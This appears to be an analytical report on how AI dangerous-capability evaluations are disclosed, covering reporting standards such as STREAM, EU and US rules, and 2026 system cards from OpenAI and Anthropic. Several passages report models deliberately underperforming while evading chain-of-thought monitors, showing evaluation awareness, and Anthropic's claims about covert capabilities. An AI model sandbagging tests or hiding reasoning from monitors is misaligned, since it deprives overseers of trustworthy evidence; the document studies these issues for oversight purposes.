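Simmons and colleagues' disclosure rules are easier to adapt. Evaluators can report when and why they stopped improving the scaffold, every setup they tried and every test they ran, including any they left out of the verdict. If they discard high-scoring runs because the model may have seen the answers in training, they can give the score with and without those runs.

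Registered reports are harder to imitate in dangerous capability testing. The journal promises to publish a study whatever the result, which removes the temptation to distort it. Nobody can promise a developer that it may release its model whatever the tests find, because the tests exist to inform that decision. The developer still has an incentive to distort the tests, so someone without a stake in the release has to be able to check the evaluators' choices.

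Incentives sometimes favour a high score. Developers advertise their models' abilities in coding and science, which overlap with dangerous ones, and an outside evaluator may attract more attention or funding with an alarming result. Developers also sometimes report results that bring them extra work, as OpenAI did when it classified Astra as Critical for cyberattacks. The choices that need the closest look therefore depend on which result the evaluator would have preferred.

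## What do reporting standards and laws ask evaluators to disclose?

The closest equivalent in AI testing to psychology's disclosure rules is STREAM, the standard for chemical and biological question sets that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025. They began with a checklist that one of them had used to analyse earlier reports, then revised it using comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria range from how evaluators graded the answers to how they recruited the human experts. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point if it also gives the further details listed. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets all the criteria.

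Only information in the report itself counts. A developer that uses a public benchmark but leaves out the human scores gets no credit for them, even if the scores are in the benchmark's own paper. Developers can keep dangerous or commercially sensitive details out of the report without losing credit if they share those details with an independent party, such as a government institute, which then provides an attestation.

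### What a score would have meant

Under STREAM, a report must state whether each test's score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a capability of concern. For full credit, it must also give the scores that would count as strong evidence, justify them, and state whether the evaluators chose them before or after running the test.

In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer preregisters that a model scoring below 60% on a test would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability. Science undergraduates score 60% on the test, and its multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A higher score would be weak evidence of that ability and would lead to more testing.

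Setting the threshold in advance stops the developer from moving it once the score is known, but a threshold does not show what score the developer expected.

STREAM also requires the report to state which results would have significantly changed its overall conclusion and, for full credit, whether the evaluators preregistered this interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. STREAM's example, about a fictional developer, lists five conditions, any three of which would have raised the model's risk level. One is that novices do at least 30 percentage points better with the model's help. The fictional developer shared the list with the British and American government institutes before testing. But a developer that writes "we did not preregister this" also gets the full point, because STREAM grades reporting and leaves the decision to preregister to the developer.

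### How hard the evaluators tried

To earn half a point on elicitation, a report has to list the methods used in each test, including prompts, tools, scaffolds and the number of attempts. Full credit requires much more detail, such as the fine-tuning data, how the team designed its prompts, and the limits on time or tokens. Separate criteria cover safeguards and model versions. If evaluators tested only an earlier snapshot, for instance, they have to estimate how its abilities differ from those of the released model.

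STREAM does not ask evaluators whether they think their elicitation was good enough, or why. McCaslin and colleagues reason that outsiders can't easily verify this, so a report should give them enough detail to judge for themselves. That works for readers who know the field well, but the evaluators have read the transcripts and seen which setups failed, so their judgement is worth having too. STREAM comes closest to asking for it when the relevant details are too sensitive to publish. An outside party should then attest that the elicitation was rigorous.

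The criterion on alternative testing conditions may be more useful to a reader than a list of methods. Evaluators must give results from major variations in safeguards, tools or similar conditions, or state that they ran none. In the example, a model averages 47.3% with the standard setup and 52.6% with additional scaffolding. With that scaffolding, a higher resource limit and the best of five answers, it averages 63.7%. From these figures, a reader can see that the score was still rising and can compare the 16-point gain with the distance to a threshold. Developers that tried no alternatives can still earn full credit by explaining why.

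### Predictions, time and disagreements

The only forecasts STREAM requires are of future performance. A report must describe how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as elicitation gets better, or over 12 to 24 months if the developer will publish the weights. For full credit, it must also explain the prediction and estimate when a model in the same family might reach an important threshold.

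These forecasts could still supply the missing prior for the next model. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test and its developer predicts in the report that the next model will score 1.5 times as high. If the next model scores 45%, readers can see from the earlier report that the developer expected 60%, and ask why the model fell short. STREAM does not require developers to make this comparison, and it accepts predictions in words, so a developer could write "we expect some improvement" and count any higher score as correct.

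Reports must also state how long the safety team had to interpret the results before release. In the example, the team had two weeks. McCaslin and colleagues treat a few hours or days as a sign of haste.

Finally, a report must state whether any notable uncertainties or disagreements arose over the results. If there were none, it must explain how the developer would have handled them. In the example, three of eight team members objected to the risk rating, each for a different reason. One thought the red-teaming might not predict what well-resourced attackers could do. This objection is about the elicitation assumption, so the criterion can bring out a judgement that STREAM doesn't ask for directly. That happens only if somebody on the team disagreed and the developer is willing to publish the disagreement.

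### What STREAM leaves out

None of the 28 criteria calls for evaluators to report what they expected this model to score or to list the tests they considered and dropped.

STREAM does cover some smaller omissions. Evaluators who used only some of a test's questions must say how they chose them, and those who give no human baseline must explain why. They must also describe important evidence from outside the reported tests. That criterion's example mentions 12 threat scenarios that the developer assessed but could not safely describe in detail. These requirements all concern completed work or gaps in tests that were run. A team that considered an agent task but never ran it because they decided it would take too long could meet every criterion without mentioning the task.

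Most of the grades also apply to individual tests. A dropped test gets no grade, so a developer could raise its average by leaving out the test it documented worst. McCaslin and colleagues discuss the problem of selective reporting in their review of earlier work. They limited the first version of STREAM partly to avoid giving safety teams much extra work, but a list of dropped tests would take only a few lines.

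### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped write STREAM. They picked reports that were among the most detailed of their time, all published before the standard. For most tests, two of them graded the reporting independently, then the whole group settled any differences. They sent their findings to the companies for comment.

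Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives, with one set for answers graded by people and another for answers graded by a model. Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria in total. At least one report partly met 16 of them, and at least one fully met eight. Reports met fewer criteria for any single test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another. Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

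No report met the other seven, which included full elicitation details and the results that would have changed the conclusion. Readers need both to interpret a low score. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold elicitation details because the details could help attackers or have commercial value. They also acknowledge that a developer that weighs all its evidence together will struggle to say in advance what would change its mind, so they would accept an indicative list of worrying results that the developer could revise later.

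Three reports from spring 2025 are weak evidence about reporting in late 2026, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

One of their examples shows that the choice of question format can hide a difference between models. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an early variant of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer per question. SecureBio's recommended format, published after OpenAI's report, requires the model to find every correct answer, which is considerably harder. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

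The easier format may have been too easy to show a difference between the two models. OpenAI's early variant also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change. STREAM asks evaluators to report and justify any departure from the test designer's recommended method, which would warn readers about such a problem once the designer has published a recommendation. A recorded forecast could have helped even earlier, because if OpenAI's evaluators had written down that they expected o3 to beat o1, the tie would have given them a reason to check the test.

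### Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the evaluators' own reasoning than STREAM. It proposes that every evaluation report justify its methods, state its assumptions and acknowledge its limitations. The assumptions include how a test relates to real-world outcomes and what counts as good performance. Evaluators would apply these principles to six kinds of information, such as who the evaluators were and what access, time and computing power they had.

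Researchers often recommend that evaluators disclose their assumptions, but evaluators rarely do so fully. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on AI evaluation, 23 of which made disclosing assumptions a central recommendation. They then graded 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and early 2025. Twelve mentioned assumptions, but none covered them comprehensively. Eighteen acknowledged limitations, and eight of those covered them comprehensively. Developers may find limitations safer to disclose because nobody can disprove a statement that tests might underestimate a model, whereas an assumption that 50 million tokens were enough might turn out to be false.

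Staufer and colleagues also ask evaluators to say what would make a result obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning or a change in how people use the model. This is useful for elicitation assumptions, which can go out of date within months. But an audit card has no place to record the score the evaluators expected.

In *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026), Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues describe an online tool they built to assemble records from published results. They used existing results because, they reasoned, evaluators have rarely filled in new forms when asked. The tool covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and flags missing information such as prompts and sampling settings.

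The reporting framework behind the tool includes preregistration, as one would expect from many of the 52 reviewed papers. But the tool collects only information likely to appear in published documents, so it leaves commitments made before a test to separate preregistration systems. Evaluators who want to record a forecast would therefore have to do so elsewhere.

The tool's findings are a good argument for recording more. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published results lacked at least one basic setting that others would need to reproduce them. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time. These figures cover AI benchmarks in general, and most readers of a dangerous capability report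 are even less likely to find a second result to compare.

### Official guidance

ISED advises evaluators to be open by default. It asks them to state the purpose of a test, the conditions of use it represents, the method and why it suits that purpose, the exact model and settings, and the uncertainty in the result. For example, if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. ISED also asks evaluators to explain where a result may not generalise, and whether a benchmark has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between models, which was the suspected problem with the virology test.

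ISED accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything. It suggests giving the public enough to understand a result, giving trusted bodies such as governments more sensitive information, and giving developers the detailed findings they need to fix vulnerabilities. It does not ask evaluators to disclose their expectations, or the tests they decided not to run, to any of these groups.

For automated tests, ISED refers evaluators to the NIST 800-2 guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It considers its own proposals consistent with that guidance but also applicable to other kinds of test. It also points to a reporting template from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It expects evaluators to use such templates more often but warns that rigid ones could encourage gaming.

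Developers have started to publish their own advice. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on November 13, 2026, gives recommendations for designing, running and reporting tests of a model's propensity to cause harm. Such a test checks whether the model did the right thing in response to a particular request, so a model can do well on it and still have a dangerous capability. The advice is therefore relevant to the quality of testing in general, but it is not a standard for dangerous capability reports.

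### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed official duties are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025. The Code helps developers comply with the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to enforce those rules began a year later. Developers can comply in other ways, but regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. For the most advanced models, the Act requires developers to evaluate them to identify and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public.

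The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits companies that sign the Code to using methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during testing. They must also match their elicitation to the abilities of likely misusers and to how the developer expects people to use the model.

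Signatories send the EU's AI Office a Model Report. It must contain all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks and describe how the company ran and scored each evaluation and elicited the model. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which lets officials check for themselves whether tools broke or the model refused. The company must justify its view that the risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. A company that relied on a 50-million-token limit could name a fall in token prices as one such condition.

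The Code also requires companies that define risk levels by what a model can do to forecast when they will have a model above the highest level they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. This forecast is closer to an evaluator's prior than anything in STREAM, but it predicts when a model will cross a broad threshold, so it would not show whether a particular test score was a surprise.

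Companies must report all relevant results, which makes it harder for them to hide a test they ran. This duty doesn't cover tests they considered but never ran. However, they must also describe how they identified risks, so the AI Office can ask why a company left a threat untested. The public usually can't, because the full report goes to the AI Office and the Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

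### American state laws and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not specifically require developers to describe their elicitation, their expectations or the tests they left out, and a summary can be very short.

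SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could give legal force to the psychologists' advice to include the word "only" when listing their measures. A developer that ran five biology tests but reported four would be taking a legal risk if it wrote "we ran only these four biology tests", but probably not if it left out "only".

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

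The California and New York laws and the EU Code also cover models that a company uses internally. According to IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, all three require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report their safeguards and the remaining risks. This matters for untested areas because an evaluation finished just before a public release comes too late to inform decisions about earlier internal use. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its public announcement.

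Illinois relies more on outside checks. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits. An auditor could ask a team what it expected and which tests it dropped, but would have trouble checking the answers if nobody recorded this at the time.

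The same is true of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments signed on September 29, 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards would be an obvious place to require records of expectations and dropped tests, since companies could show the records to the auditor and otherwise keep them confidential.

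The table compares what each standard or law requires evaluators to disclose about the three judgements.

| Standard or law | What evaluators expected | Why elicitation was enough | What they left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM, August 2025 | Only predictions of future performance | Detailed methods, but no judgement of whether they were enough | Missing human baselines and alternative conditions, but not dropped tests |
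| Staufer and colleagues' Audit Cards, 2025 | No | Assumptions and reasons for the methods | Scope and limitations |
| Ghosh and colleagues' Evaluation Cards, June 2026 | Left to preregistration systems | Published settings only | Missing documentation, but not dropped tests |
| ISED's guidance | No | Why the method suits the purpose | Limits of the result |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | When a model will exceed the highest risk level reached so far | State-of-the-art methods, described to the AI Office | How the company identified risks, but not dropped tests |
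| California's SB 53, in force January 2026 | No | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force January 2027 | Not among its main duties | Not among its main duties | Not among its main duties |
| Illinois's SB 315, in force January 2027 | Not among its main duties | Not among its main duties | Not among its main duties |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Not among its reported commitments | Not among its reported commitments | Not among its reported commitments |

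## What do recent system cards disclose?

The standards and laws above leave most decisions about disclosure to the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both published long system cards in autumn 2026. For each card, we can ask what the evaluators expected, why they thought their elicitation was enough, what they left untested and why, and what result would have changed their conclusion.

If a card doesn't answer one of these questions, the developer may not have done the work, or may have done it and kept it private. For example, a team may have made a forecast in a meeting and left it out of the card. Most gaps aren't labelled, though one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports lists "[Appendix redacted]" in its contents, so readers know that something is missing.

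### OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published something close to an expectation. It announced that it had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. In the September 3 system card, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

OpenAI explained in another pre-release update that a model can reach this threshold in either of two ways. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

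The early announcement shows how OpenAI's view developed, but OpenAI had already seen scores when it wrote it, so it doesn't record what evaluators expected beforehand. The haste suggests that the results were a surprise, but only a forecast from before those few days could confirm that.

A developer that strengthens its safeguards because it "cannot rule out" a capability does not have to argue that its elicitation was adequate, since better elicitation could only add to the case for those safeguards. OpenAI did need to argue this in biology, because it concluded that Astra falls short of Critical. It gave numerical thresholds, so readers know what score would have changed the result of each test, but calling the scores a lower bound does not show that the elicitation was adequate.

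Readers also can't tell how many of the four Critical biology tests Astra needed to pass to change OpenAI's overall verdict. At the High level, three passes out of four were enough for OpenAI to apply the rating as a precaution, but it is unclear whether one pass out of four would have been enough at the Critical level.

Low scores are less reassuring if a model can hide deliberate underperformance. OpenAI disclosed in the card's opening summary that Astra can deliberately underperform without being caught by monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra underperformed deliberately in the biology tests. But it does mean that when a monitor flags nothing, that is weaker evidence that the model was trying its best.

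As an invented example, suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model underperformed on purpose. If their monitor catches 90% of such cases and never raises a false alarm, a clean report lowers the chance to about 1%. If the monitor catches only 30%, the chance is still about 7%.

OpenAI's card also has a public change log, a good practice that would be easy to extend to dangerous capability tests. The log records that OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores on September 22 because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. HealthBench measures the quality of medical answers, not a dangerous ability, but the correction shows that a faulty setup can go unnoticed until after publication. The log also records that OpenAI removed a comparison plot it thought was confusing, which readers would otherwise know only if they had saved the first version.

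OpenAI also named two tests of prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads) that it had stopped using. It explained that recent models had saturated them, meaning the models scored so well that the tests no longer distinguished between them. OpenAI disclosed this in one sentence, and most dropped capability tests could be reported as briefly.

The card contains one explicit statement about expectations, in its section on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI wrote that the lower scores of its older models were "expected", because the prompts had been designed to defeat earlier models. This reason is convincing, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI predicted the lower scores before running the test or explained them afterwards.

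### How OpenAI sorted the tests for GPT-6.2

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's conclusions that both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Sol does not meet it.

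OpenAI groups the tests in this card by what it used them for. In biology, one group is headed "Evaluations used to assess High biological capabilities", another covers the Critical level, and a third contains "Additional informational assessments". Readers can therefore see which low scores the verdict depends on. Without these groups, a developer could emphasise whichever tests gave the result it wanted.

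The grouping protects against this only if OpenAI decided on it before seeing the results. Suppose a developer runs eight tests and plans to base its verdict on four. If one of the four gives an alarming score, the developer could move it to the informational group, and the card would show no sign of the change. An answer to STREAM's question about whether evaluators set their interpretation in advance would supply the missing information. Meanwhile, readers can compare successive cards. If OpenAI used a test to assess a threshold in one card and listed it as informational in the next, OpenAI should explain the change.

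OpenAI words the cybersecurity heading slightly differently, as "Evaluations used to inform the assessment of Critical cybersecurity capabilities", which suggests that the tests were one input among several. This fits its account of the first Astra, where it combined benchmarks with expert judgement. A particular score on those tests would therefore not necessarily have reversed the verdict.

For AI self-improvement, the card has a group of tests for the High level and a group of informational assessments, but no group for the Critical level. GPT-6.2 Astra has reached High, so Critical is the next threshold it could cross. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think the model was far from Critical, and an informational test may be relevant. But the card doesn't give readers a set of results that OpenAI used to decide that the model falls short of Critical, whereas it does for biology.

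Mowshowitz reports that biology scores fell slightly on the High-level tests compared with the previous model, while the Critical-level tests showed a small net improvement. A newer model might be expected to outscore its predecessor, and a lower score may reflect more refusals, chance or less effort. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz worries about underperformance in biology, though more from a general concern than because of these scores. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology but isn't confident that they don't.

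A recorded forecast would show whether the drop surprised OpenAI's evaluators, though it would not settle the matter. If they had expected an increase, readers would want to know what they did to investigate.

### Anthropic's move to overall judgements

Until early 2026, Anthropic's evaluators mainly tried to rule a capability in or out, and the answer determined which safeguards the model needed. The February 2026 policy emphasises overall risk instead. Under this policy, Anthropic publishes a system card for each new model and regular Risk Reports that cover all its models (see *Section 2*). If a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic has to discuss how the model affects the previous Risk Report.

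Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under this policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated April 7, describes "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. The duty to revisit the Risk Report is meant for this kind of change.

Anthropic still decides whether each model has crossed the CB-1 or CB-2 threshold. In August it revised its thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research, and it listed both revisions near the start of the August report. Readers need that list because moving a threshold can change a model's status even if its abilities stay the same.

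Under the new arrangement, readers can use the last Risk Report as a rough substitute for a prior. It records what Anthropic believed before testing the next model, and that model's system card describes what has changed. However, Anthropic states these beliefs in terms such as "low", so readers can see a change only if it moves the rating into another category.

It is also harder to say what result would have changed an overall judgement. With a cut-off of 60%, a score of 61% changes the answer, but evaluators making an overall judgement can weigh a high score against other findings. However, they can also respond to events that no test was designed to measure.

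Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk, the risk of catastrophic harm from a model pursuing goals or behaving in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, described an existing model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low" alignment risk. The Risk Report published three weeks later rated misalignment risk "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving the company's models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

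Here Anthropic recorded a belief, found evidence that fit it poorly, and published its new belief along with the reason for the change. This is one of the clearest disclosed changes of mind in the 2026 cards. Readers still don't know how much stronger the evidence would have to be for Anthropic to raise the rating again.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a somewhat more capable model has crossed a threshold. He adds that this usually leads to good decisions.

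### Three verdicts on novel weapons

Anthropic explains its reasoning about CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, across three system cards. On September 1, it concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 does not reach the threshold, mainly because the model had weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement.

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Anthropic concluded that this model also falls short of CB-2, partly because it had not improved on "several of the weaknesses" that Anthropic had considered "disqualifying for CB-2" in Mythos 5.1. This partly explains what would change the conclusion, since a model without those weaknesses would be a serious candidate for CB-2. Because Anthropic had already published its concerns about Mythos 5.1, readers could check whether it judged Opus 5.5 by the same ones.

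The word "several" is imprecise, though. Opus 5.5 may have improved on the other weaknesses, and Anthropic did not specify in its summary how many would have to disappear before it changed its verdict. If there were six weaknesses and a model overcame four, two evaluators could reach different verdicts from the same results.

For Mythos 5.2, the November model, Anthropic asked people to use the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders then scored their reports. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic gave these results:

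- No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

The estimated time saving rose by almost 80% between two models released less than two months apart, but feasibility remained poor. The model is advancing quickly if time saved matters most for replacing rare specialists, but is still far from the threshold if feasibility matters more. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's failures, including "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" such as overestimating the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

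Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2 but asks what higher number would have changed the verdict. His request is reasonable because, if the next model scores 4 out of 10 and saves 25 days, Anthropic could argue either that this is another modest step or that the model has reached CB-2. Even a rough answer, such as a feasibility score of 6 from more than one team, would give readers something to compare the next result with. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method will detect when someone works out how to overcome the model's remaining failures.

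The participants' own estimates deserve some caution, because people can badly misjudge what they would have achieved without AI. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial, for example, wrongly believed that AI had saved them time. The graders' estimate of 15 days is also untested.

Anthropic also disclosed that the teams had significant operational problems, some of which came from the products and tools they were using and not necessarily from the model. Disclosing these problems was good practice, because they probably lowered the scores. A well-resourced weapons team, the group CB-2 concerns, could fix its tools and would have more than 16 hours, so a feasibility score of 3 may understate what such a team could do with the same model. An estimate of how much time the teams lost would help readers judge by how much.

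### AI research, cyberattacks and manipulation

Anthropic is more specific about what would change its view on automated AI research. In the Opus 5.5 card, it wrote that its own measurements had not detected a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" of its development work. Readers can watch for the 2× figure, but "sustained" and "AI-attributable" leave some room for interpretation. A company that sped up by 2.2 times for one month could argue that the acceleration was not sustained, or that new staff and computers had caused part of it.

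Anthropic stated a kind of expectation for Mythos 5.1 when it wrote that the model's ability to accelerate AI research inside the company was "in line with current trends". A trend implies a forecast, because readers can extend it to the next model and see how far the result departs from it, but they need the trend line and its uncertainty to do so. The same system card includes a section on the trajectory of a general capability index, so Anthropic has at least part of what it would need to publish a forecast for its next model.

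Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 does not trigger its threshold for automated research. He cites an estimate by METR that AI speeds up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If the criterion is still a factor of 2, this estimate can't show that Anthropic is below it. However, METR may define acceleration differently from Anthropic, and its figure describes the company's work as a whole, not the contribution of a single model.

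METR (2026) explains that its contribution to the Mythos 5.2 card contains observations from September 23, made before it finished the broader assessment, which drew on much more internal information. A reader who relied on the card alone would therefore get METR's earlier view.

On cyberattacks, Anthropic wrote of Opus 5.5, "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." OpenAI, by contrast, said it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. The statements don't conflict, since they concern different models, but a team with weak tests could truthfully write either one about the same model. Anthropic's statement is reassuring only if its testers tried hard enough to elicit such capabilities, and the statement includes no argument that they did.

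High scores can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic tested how well a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run a simulated covert influence campaign. The model scored in the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared to be saturated and used simulated people as targets.

Both reasons are sound, and Anthropic deserves credit for putting the score in its executive summary. But it must have known before the test that the targets were simulated. If a score in the Tier 2 range could not be conclusive, and a low score would presumably have counted as good news, then the test could only produce reassuring evidence. If Anthropic had written down beforehand how it would interpret a high score, readers would know whether it reclassified the test after seeing the result.

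### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 14, 2026) is the most explicit of these documents about its reasoning. Its assessment of misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, each with a supporting argument, much like a safety case, so a critic can identify which claim they reject. Two of the claims correspond closely to the judgements discussed here.

Claim 1 is that "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning roughly that they could not do much harm without being noticed. The claim depends on elicitation, because a model that hides its ability to act covertly would look the same in a weak test as a model that lacks it. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in the first limitation it lists, "Models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe."

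Claim 7 is "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic considered enough of the ways misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. Few developers state this so plainly. It is probably the hardest of the eight claims to support, because nobody can list the threats they have missed. Anthropic gives it about two pages, compared with about nine for Claim 1.

The other three limitations are that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The four limitations don't include the possibility that Anthropic missed a whole kind of threat, which is the obvious way Claim 7 could fail. The report does have a separate section on considerations outside its scope.

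Anthropic gives four arguments for Claim 3, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist without Anthropic knowing. One draws on its experience with earlier models, two on training processes, and one on its alignment assessment of the current models. Each argument alone concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the overall conclusion of "very unlikely" depends on how Anthropic combines them.

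How much the arguments together lower the probability of misalignment depends on how independent they are. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and each argument alone would cut the odds of misalignment to a third. Four independent arguments would lower the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1%. If all four shared the same flaw, so that the last three added nothing to the first, the probability would still be 25%. Anthropic's arguments use different kinds of evidence and probably don't share every flaw, so under these assumptions the probability is somewhere between the two. These numbers are invented, but an evaluator could publish real estimates in the same form.

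*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report from a cybersecurity perspective, notes that Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as "low" but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests have saturated. This saturation leaves a gap in testing that Anthropic did not choose. Anthropic can still run the tests, but it has to rely more on expert judgement.

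The commentary also points out that Anthropic retroactively changed its rating for known chemical and biological weapons for the worse after discovering a gap in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, Anthropic assumed that its classifiers, programs that block help with biological weapons, were running where they were not. Anthropic could revise the rating because it knew which conclusion had depended on the classifiers. A wrong assumption about capability, rather than safeguards, can be corrected in a similar way.

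In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomes how much Anthropic revealed, including alarming details it did not have to disclose, though he is presuming that it isn't leaving out the worst. Readers of any voluntary report have to make the same assumption, and an outside reviewer with access to the full version could check it.

### The two developers compared

The table gives the most informative answer that each developer's documents offer to the four questions.

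| Question | OpenAI's cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 | Anthropic's August Risk Report and its cards from Mythos 5.1 to 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What did evaluators expect? | A pre-release warning that they "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities | Earlier risk ratings, and acceleration of AI research "in line with current trends" |
| Why was elicitation enough? | No claim that it was for Astra's biology scores, which OpenAI called a "lower bound" | An argument that covert capabilities are unlikely, and a report of tool problems in the Mythos 5.2 exercise |
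| What went untested, and why? | Less testing of chemistry than biology, because biological threats could be more severe | Experts mostly tested an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic considered representative |
| What would have changed the conclusion? | Numerical thresholds for individual biology tests | Fewer weaknesses "disqualifying for CB-2", or a sustained twofold acceleration of AI development |

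OpenAI is clearer about which scores matter, while Anthropic is clearer about how its evidence leads to a verdict. Both are weakest at reporting what the evaluators expected. Readers can infer something about those expectations from a warning, a rating or a trend, but none of these is a predicted score that they could compare with the result.

### Awareness of being tested: how often and how much

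The most detailed criticism of a missing figure concerns alignment tests, which examine how a model chooses to behave, rather than dangerous capability tests. On November 12, a LessWrong contributor criticised the Mythos 5.2 card for reporting how often the model recognises a test but not what effect this has. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) focuses on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. In the audit, an investigator reviews each transcript using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores the signs of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness seems connected to a concrete choice the model made.

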